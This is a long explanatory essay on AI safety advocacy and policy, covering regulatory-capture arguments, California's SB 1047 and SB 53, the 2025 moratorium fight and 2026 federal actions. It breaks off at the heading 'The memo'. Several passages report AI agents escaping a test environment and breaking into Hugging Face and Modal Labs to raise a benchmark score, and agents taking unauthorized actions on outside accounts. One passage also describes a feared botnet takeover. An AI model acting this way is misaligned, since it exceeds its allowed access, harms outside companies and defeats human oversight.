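Both of Wiener's bills tried to spare small companies. SB 1047 generally applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and most of the duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $5 million, the smallest company subject to all of SB 53 would spend about one percent of its revenue on it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption, although its own revenue was far too high for it to qualify. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller developers of frontier models still have a few duties, such as reporting serious incidents, though any company that can pay to train such a model can afford to file those reports.

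Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued in Politico that rules for frontier models would help startups by imposing costs on OpenAI and Anthropic that startups didn't have to pay. Many AI experts disagreed, partly about which startups he meant. A company that builds a medical app on someone else's model never reaches the threshold for these rules, and it may gain if the law makes its supplier test the model more carefully. But a company that hopes to overtake Anthropic must eventually cross the threshold, and under a licensing system it would need the government's permission just as it became a serious competitor.

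So the thresholds are a good answer to Sacks, who complained about damage to startups in general. They are a weaker answer to Raji, who objected to licensing, which neither California bill required. Amodei's argument that Anthropic wouldn't want to harm startups because they are among its most important customers is also only a partial answer, since it doesn't apply to startups that want to replace Anthropic's models with their own.

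Large labs can also benefit when a rule falls on someone else. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study the incentives of a company that develops a base model and another that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that badly designed minimum requirements can make AI less safe overall, because the base model's developer relies on the safety work that the law requires of the other company. Real companies may behave differently from those in the mathematical model, but some small European software companies had a related fear about the AI Act. The safety community has mostly asked for duties on the base model's developer, the opposite of what a large lab hoping to pass the cost on would want.

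### Do the large labs want these rules?

Several of the largest labs have opposed safety rules, which they ought to have supported if the rules protected them. Sam Altman did ask Congress for licensing in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse SB 53. OpenAI's policy team lobbied against that bill, saying it preferred uniform federal rules, and accepted the law only after it passed.

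The AI Now Institute's views only partly support the capture argument. It believes the government let industry experts lead on AI regulation, but it also wrote that much of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", even though the bill was narrow.

OpenAI also treated some safety advocates as opponents. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, and to six other nonprofits that had criticized the company. Zeff reported that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Elon Musk, who was suing the company. But it also asked Encode for communications about SB 53. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

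All this makes a plan by the industry as a whole very unlikely, but companies could still benefit by accident. A company may oppose a rule because it expects the rule to cost it more than it would gain from weaker competition, yet the rule could still hurt small rivals more. OpenAI's preference for federal rules could also be self-interested, since a weak federal law might override stronger state ones. Altman risked little by supporting licensing, because Congress was unlikely to pass it.

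### Anthropic as a company and an ally

Anthropic is harder to judge than the rest of the industry. In 2023 several people at institutions funded by Open Philanthropy promoted licensing, but Anthropic, which had some of the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, opposed it. Besides Jeff Alstott, RAND's Jason Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security advocated it after Open Philanthropy had funded his research in 2020. If these researchers were working for Anthropic's benefit, they chose a policy that Clark, one of its founders, had publicly rejected.

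But Anthropic was then a two-year-old company trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a challenger has an obvious reason to dislike licenses. By September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Dario Amodei stood apart from the rest of the industry in calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. Depending on the details, that could amount to licensing. The capture theory predicts that a company will come to like barriers once they protect it from competitors. Someone who sincerely feared AI would also have wanted stricter rules as the models became more powerful, so the timing fits both explanations.

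Anthropic can also profit from safety rules without hurting any startup. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety protocols, which Anthropic had done since 2023. The law therefore required little new work from Anthropic, and probably more from large competitors that had done less. This gives Anthropic a commercial interest in the law even though its thresholds exempt startups. That interest doesn't necessarily make the law bad for the public, just as a brake standard isn't necessarily bad because a carmaker with good brakes supports it.

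Anthropic's staff also supply much of the community's support inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies, had 1,134 signatories in late July, including 533 from Anthropic (47 percent), 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei and Clark both signed. The list covers only people at AI companies, so it doesn't measure how much of the wider community works for Anthropic. Still, advocates who want support from insiders have a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company.

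AI safety advocates have not always served the interests of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named Anthropic among the companies that had banned military uses of their models and then gradually reversed course. It described the industry's move into military AI as an emerging source of harm.

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have been harsher. One called Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investor influence, and argued that fundraising and competition drove its decisions more than formal safety rules did. The writer also accused the company of hiding non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and of backing off only after OpenAI drew public criticism for a similar practice.

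Anthropic and the AI safety community don't always act together, but money could bring them closer. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity, and another writer on the forum worried about what would happen if donations from the company's staff became the main funding for the groups meant to oversee it. Such groups might soften their criticism without being asked.

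### Using safety research to argue against rules

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how safety research could contribute to that outcome. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety, so their criticism comes at least partly from within the field.

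Yew and Judge start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks, whose developers tried to design their way around copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it, and by changing it he mostly meant lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technology can also help companies change the law, and their most persuasive example is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities.

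AI companies cite safety testing both to support voluntary commitments and to oppose binding rules. A company promises to add certain safeguards if its tests find a certain ability, and it describes the tests as rigorous, which makes the promise more credible. But when legislators propose binding rules, the company says the science of testing is still too new. OpenAI called the field "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the government, and Amodei wrote in his 2024 letter on SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and academics then work on better tests, sometimes with company money, which gives the voluntary system more authority as a substitute for law and gives legislators another reason to wait.

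Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to Wall Street's credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to give good ratings to the banks that paid them. They note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for a fund for independent safety research, and that Britain's AI institute often doesn't publish its test results or say whether companies acted on them. They make a related argument about open models, noting that Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act and that the final law exempts some of it.

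They also worry about alignment methods in which one AI system supervises another. European Parliament documents said that Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, "ensures" that a model follows its rules. An official who believes that may see less need for human oversight, and it may become harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests and methods are useless, or that everyone who develops them is trying to prevent regulation. Their evidence is mostly companies' own documents, which show what companies argued but not whether legislators believed them. SB 1047 is a partial exception, since Wiener weakened the bill after Anthropic objected. But Anthropic then cautiously favored the bill, and it endorsed SB 53 a year later. Anthropic's "too early" argument turned out to be an argument for a lighter law. It may also have been correct, because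 a law requiring companies to use a bad test could be hard to fix.

Birhane and colleagues looked for industry influence more broadly. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. This is good evidence that press accounts often describe these tactics, but the count doesn't measure how often the tactics changed a policy.

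Yew and Judge's argument is probably more uncomfortable for the AI safety community than Sacks's is. The community's members developed many of these tests to find out when a model was dangerous, and a company can cite the same research as a reason to wait.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Raji made the same complaint about Congress. If she is right, advocates could help AI companies without getting any rules passed, by taking up time lawmakers might have spent on bias, privacy or copyright.

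*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. In one common version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. And even if the fear did attract investors, more investment wouldn't necessarily make people care less about biased hiring software. The paper also notes that companies talk a great deal about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands.

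Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes ordinary people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

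The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how serious they would be. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

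| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
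| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings fell. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 cutoff. The drop didn't appear in the third study, which was larger. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

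This is fairly good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people stop caring about present harms. But the participants saw five headlines once, while the public has had years of coverage. They could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a Senate committee has limited hearings and staff, so time spent on bioweapons leaves less for credit scoring.

Venkatasubramanian was worried about this kind of limit when he told Politico that Congress might give AI "one shot" and then stop paying attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A RAND spokesman replied to the worry in 2023 that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same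 time. A think tank with hundreds of researchers can do that, but it is less clear that a senator with one aide who understands AI can.

Legislatures' record since then gives the distraction claim little support. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in the same session as many other AI bills, and in 2025 the state adopted rules for companion chatbots within weeks of SB 53. Congress has passed far less, but its Take It Down Act of 2025 dealt with a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-made fakes. By then Congress had heard warnings about extinction for two years but had not passed a law requiring safety tests for frontier models.

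## Why did the community look beaten in 2025 and stronger by mid-2026?

Commentators began to write off the AI safety community in the spring of 2024, and the first months of Donald Trump's second term seemed to prove them right. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and his vice president mocked safety worries in front of foreign leaders. By the summer of 2026, the same administration had set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release and briefly forced Anthropic to take its best models off the market. Safety advocates contributed to this change, but new AI models and people who distrusted Big Tech for other reasons contributed more.

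### An early obituary

In May 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a Bloomberg column that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement. In *The death of the AI safety movement?*, an excerpt on the blog Marginal Revolution, he dated the peak to the pause letter of March 2023, which he thought was a bad idea and said "got nowhere". He also cited Chuck Schumer's new roadmap, which promised money for AI research and treated the American lead over China as a matter of national security. The big companies kept releasing better models, and he expected competition to produce more.

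Cowen was right that Congress wasn't going to slow AI down. But he also wrote that the biggest obstacle to AI development was the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states, which is odd if the movement was dying. One of them was SB 1047, which he described as requiring "pre-approval" for advanced systems, although it had no licensing rule. He expected Washington to take over and set milder rules, as it usually had after a rush of state bills. In 2025 Congress twice tried and failed to override the states.

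### The reversals of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and replaced it three days later with one on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. The revocation ended the reporting rules that RAND had helped draft, less than 15 months after Biden signed them. Congress had never made them law, so Trump could cancel them without its approval.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. He added that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a milder line that Hodges (2025) quotes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* but that reports of the speech usually left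 out.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) also lists the center's duties, which included testing models for risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the advocacy groups founded in 2023, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". As an advocate, he had reasons to present the change favorably, but the list of duties supports his description.

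In July Trump launched an AI action plan at an event in Washington. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called the event a "victory lap" for accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible. She thought that both safety and ethics advocates had lost their say in AI policy. If they regained it, she guessed, it would be "because something goes wrong", not because anyone had won a philosophical argument.

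The plan directed the Commerce Department to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. None of these was a main concern of the AI safety community. Kraus (2025) explains in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that some Republicans thought "AI safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Britain made a similar cut in February, when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institutes in both countries kept much of the work on catastrophic misuse that the community cared about, while ethics researchers lost more of theirs.

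Kraus also shows that the retreat went beyond Trump. A statement on AI from the Group of Seven rich democracies didn't contain the word "safety", the European Commission withdrew a planned law on AI liability, and Britain kept postponing its AI bill. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, a year before Trump's election. Kraus attributes the wider change to Trump, competition with China, lobbying and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable.

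Leicht, a writer sympathetic to the community, gave a bleaker diagnosis in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. Leicht argued that the methods of 2023 had worked because politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed expert advice. By 2025 they thought they did understand it, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Voters said they supported safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. In Leicht's view, the cause was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but Democrats didn't care enough about it to defend it. Leicht advised advocates not to chase quick wins through state laws or alliances with groups that had other complaints about AI. The fight over state laws that summer tested that advice.

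### Who defeated the moratorium?

Most opponents noticed the ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in Trump's budget bill only after the House had passed the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the ban the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Sacks also supported it. Republicans could pass the budget without any Democratic votes, so the ban's survival depended on a few Republican senators. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as early rebels in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

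Their allies had little in common apart from opposing the ban.

| Opponents | What they did | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the activist Mike Davis | Urged viewers to call senators and lobbied Senator Marsha Blackburn; Davis also texted Trump | "Amnesty" for Big Tech |
| 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states | Wrote to Congress | The states' power to protect residents |
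| Child-safety groups | Campaigned against the ban | Laws protecting children online |
| Religious conservatives | Joined the opposition | Children, and humanity's special place in creation |
| Encode, ARI and the legal research group LawAI | Built the coalition and analyzed the bill's wording | Catastrophic risks, along with nearer harms |

In the final days, the outcome depended on Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned for children's safety online. On Sunday, June 29, she and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on copying a performer's likeness. That night LawAI published an analysis showing that the text might not protect those laws, because it exempted only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On Monday advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, and Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's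 office. She abandoned the deal that night and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban.

Accounts differ on who changed Blackburn's mind. IAPP's *A view from DC* credits a letter from 130 organizations about the same wording. The LessWrong post *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* repeats a claim that Bannon's show played a key role. In AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state AI laws*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, called Republican hostility to Big Tech the "differentiating factor". Many of these people had reasons to claim credit or explain away a defeat. But the loophole that LawAI found was the main objection that Monday, so the safety groups probably influenced the result. This is some of the better evidence of their influence on federal policy, though nobody has shown that Blackburn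 would have kept the deal without them.

The 99–1 margin makes the victory look bigger than it was. Once Cruz saw that he would lose, he endorsed the amendment, and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* notes that its author had complained that the AI safety community kept losing every major policy fight, less than a day before it won one. The article still calls the vote a win for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept the ban when she thought it would spare child-safety laws, and the author bets that a ban on laws like SB 1047 alone would have passed. That seems right, and it qualifies Leicht's advice, because the alliance worked on terms that suited its larger members.

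The victory was also defensive, and that autumn the White House and its allies tried again to override state laws, this time through the annual defense bill. Negotiators eventually removed the provision, as Jones describes in *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding.

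### Anthropic, the Pentagon and Mythos

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use", designated the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

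The dispute is little evidence that the community's influence was growing. It was over Anthropic's contract, and safety advocates did not start it. It won Anthropic sympathy at rival labs, but it also left the company, which had the closest ties to the community, on worse terms with the government than any of its competitors.

Anthropic's next model, Mythos, changed the relationship within weeks. It was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic at first gave it to only about 50 companies, because it feared hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. When Anthropic wanted to expand access to 120 companies, the White House objected on security grounds. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products while the department defended the supply-chain label in court. In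 April Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump then said a Pentagon deal with Anthropic was "possible", as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported.

By May, officials were discussing a formal review of new models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI early access to theirs. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the change to "Mythos". Its author disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, but others shared his view.

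Mythos can't be the whole explanation, though. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet the White House paid less attention to who could use it. Officials seem to have reacted partly to Anthropic's warning and its decision to hold Mythos back. A company less worried about misuse might have released it without a warning. Safety advocates didn't cause the alarm, but their earlier work helped, because Britain's institute and CAISI, which they had supported, already had staff who could test such models.

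David Sacks left his job as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March. Neither Kahn nor Platformer connects his exit with anything safety advocates did. He took a seat on the president's science and technology council and still attended briefings on AI policy.

### The order Trump canceled and the one he signed

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on Thursday, May 21. The order would let companies volunteer to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan. That week, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, had asked the president to go further and have the government approve powerful models before release.

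Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony, while some of the executives he had invited were on their way to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken to him since Wednesday night. Musk denied influencing the decision and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Sacks had told officials earlier in the week that he would not oppose the order. But according to Politico, he then warned Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system, and that a later president could make it compulsory.

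A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Axios did not name the person, but the Substack article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* attributes the words to Sacks. The remark described the order's supporters poorly, because they included OpenAI and officials worried about foreign hackers.

The calls are strong evidence of industry influence, because Trump changed course within hours of at least some of them. Semafor adds that industry opponents had allies in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council. But the order had other problems. Agencies were fighting over who would run the tests, and people in the industry wondered why the Treasury had a leading role. Wiles publicly rebuked the council's own director for suggesting a system like the one for approving drugs. Axios' source also said that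 Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

Twelve days later, Trump signed a weaker version. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, shows that the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, so they got 60 of the 76 days they had wanted cut. People who wanted government testing still gained something compared with having no order.

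The order also suited the community less than its supporters in the press sometimes implied. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* defines a model as a "covered frontier model" if the director of the NSA decides that its hacking abilities cross a classified threshold. A model that was good at deceiving its supervisors but bad at hacking would not qualify. Under the order's terms, nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing system.

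On June 12, ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone. The administration said it feared that hostile actors would get around the safeguards. It let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and lifted the controls on June 30. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to settle the dispute.

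Many safety advocates wanted the government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, and here it did so, but it targeted the company most sympathetic to them. Amodei had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and there is no sign that advocates asked for the ban. The government had also used a trade law with no published standard for what made a model too dangerous. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim had already objected to the White House deciding case by case who could use Mythos, and wrote that it "can't keep making it up as it goes along".

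### OpenAI's agents and the call to prepare for a slowdown

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test of hacking skills. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

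Goldman had predicted that something would have to go wrong, and this incident was very close to what the community had been warning about. Like the boat-racing agent in Jack Clark's speech, OpenAI's agents had pursued a high score in a way nobody intended, but on real companies' computers. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) connected the incident to decades of warnings from safety researchers. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, reported that some people saw it as a "warning shot".

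Advocates had probably shaped how people understood the incident, though they didn't cause it. Without years of argument about AI systems that pursue a goal too literally, reporters might have covered it as an ordinary security failure. Even Sam Altman, whose company had opposed SB 1047, said the breach had affected him "viscerally". OpenAI paused training for a time, and Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to the company with questions. His office's *Oversight letter to OpenAI* also cites findings from Britain's AI Security Institute that agents running on another OpenAI model had taken two unauthorized actions involving real outside accounts and services.

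A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 on August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

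Their request was much more modest than the 2023 pause letter's. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needed them. Zvi, who supported the letter, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was "not a call to change the pace of development now". This modesty probably helped to attract signatures, as did the competition the statement describes, in which no company or country wants to slow down alone. It is less clear how much the Hugging Face incident contributed to the letter, because organizing more than a thousand people at rival companies in a week would be difficult, but the incident certainly gave the letter a better audience.

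### Which explanation fits the timing?

The change of government explains why the community fell so quickly. Biden's order would probably have survived under Kamala Harris, and her vice president would not have given Vance's speech. But Trump was also president throughout the recovery, so a change of party can't explain why his administration created a new testing system after ending an earlier one.

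Industry access is a better explanation for Trump not signing the May order than for what happened in June. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks could presumably still reach him then, and he signed an order anyway. They had more success with its terms, as the shorter review shows. Companies were also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the May order, so only the companies that opposed it got their way.

Model capabilities are the explanation that best fits the order of events. The White House started discussing reviews after it saw what Mythos could do, and Altman began talking about pacing after his own company's agents had escaped. This explanation does little to account for the Senate's rejection of the moratorium, which came months before Mythos existed. It also doesn't explain why officials reacted so differently to two models with similar abilities.

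Public opinion helps to explain the moratorium vote, and it made the later changes safer for Republicans. Polls found that most Americans, including most Republicans, worried about what AI would do to jobs, schools and children's mental health. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block those that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so it had an interest in the result, and Leicht's complaint that voters don't treat the issue as a priority applies to this poll too. Opinion changes too slowly to explain a reversal that took a few weeks. It probably mattered more by limiting what Trump could do for the accelerationists without angering his own supporters.

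Some advocates felt much more confident by 2026. In *A deal not worth making*, Hashim argued that they were negotiating with Congress "from a position of strength" because voters wanted AI regulated, and that they should give little away. But in June, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, he conceded that advocates would not decide whether a promising federal bill passed. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical of the bill.

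## Why did the Trump administration attack effective altruism in September 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that the industry should slow down, and Trump officials blamed effective altruism. The officials had practical reasons to reject a slowdown, including the stock market and competition with China. Effective altruism, a small movement with some odd ideas, was also an easier opponent than Elon Musk, who had backed the call for a slowdown. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a planned operation, but most of its evidence shows only that people in AI safety know one another.

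### A resignation and an essay

On September 8, US time, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the thread, which is quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

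Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperformed people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

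On September 12, Dario Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was OpenAI's July hacking incident, which alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

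His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as employees, and he wanted governments to require its rivals to do the same. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

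Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" and that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. So he rejected the AI safety community's most famous demand while asking for something similar three years after it was made.

Other executives agreed within hours. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right." Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the idea for weeks and would admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but said the details still needed work.

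### Officials name an enemy

Trump rejected the idea at once, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on Monday, September 14, "The robots will not be taking over," and calling it a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. In posts quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called people who warned about AI or opposed data centers "Revolutionaries" and predicted that they would turn out to be working for people who did not have the country's interests at heart.

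None of those posts named effective altruism, but the X account of the chief technology officer at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. That officer is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement, believes Michael was the first person to publicly link Amodei's call to effective altruism. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer notes that Michael didn't explain what was dystopian about encouraging altruism.

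Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him without a date. Hegseth was probably referring to Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, since Amodei asked nothing of the military in his September essay.

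David Sacks, who still advised Trump, said that groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness. He had been making this argument since at least November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He called the foundation's grants "propaganda money". As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the poll can't show that Open Philanthropy caused this gap, because Chinese and American respondents differ in many ways that might affect their views of AI.

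By September 17, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy. In the posts and interviews that reporters quoted, Michael's office and Sacks attacked the movement by name the most, while Trump attacked the fear of AI.

### The memo

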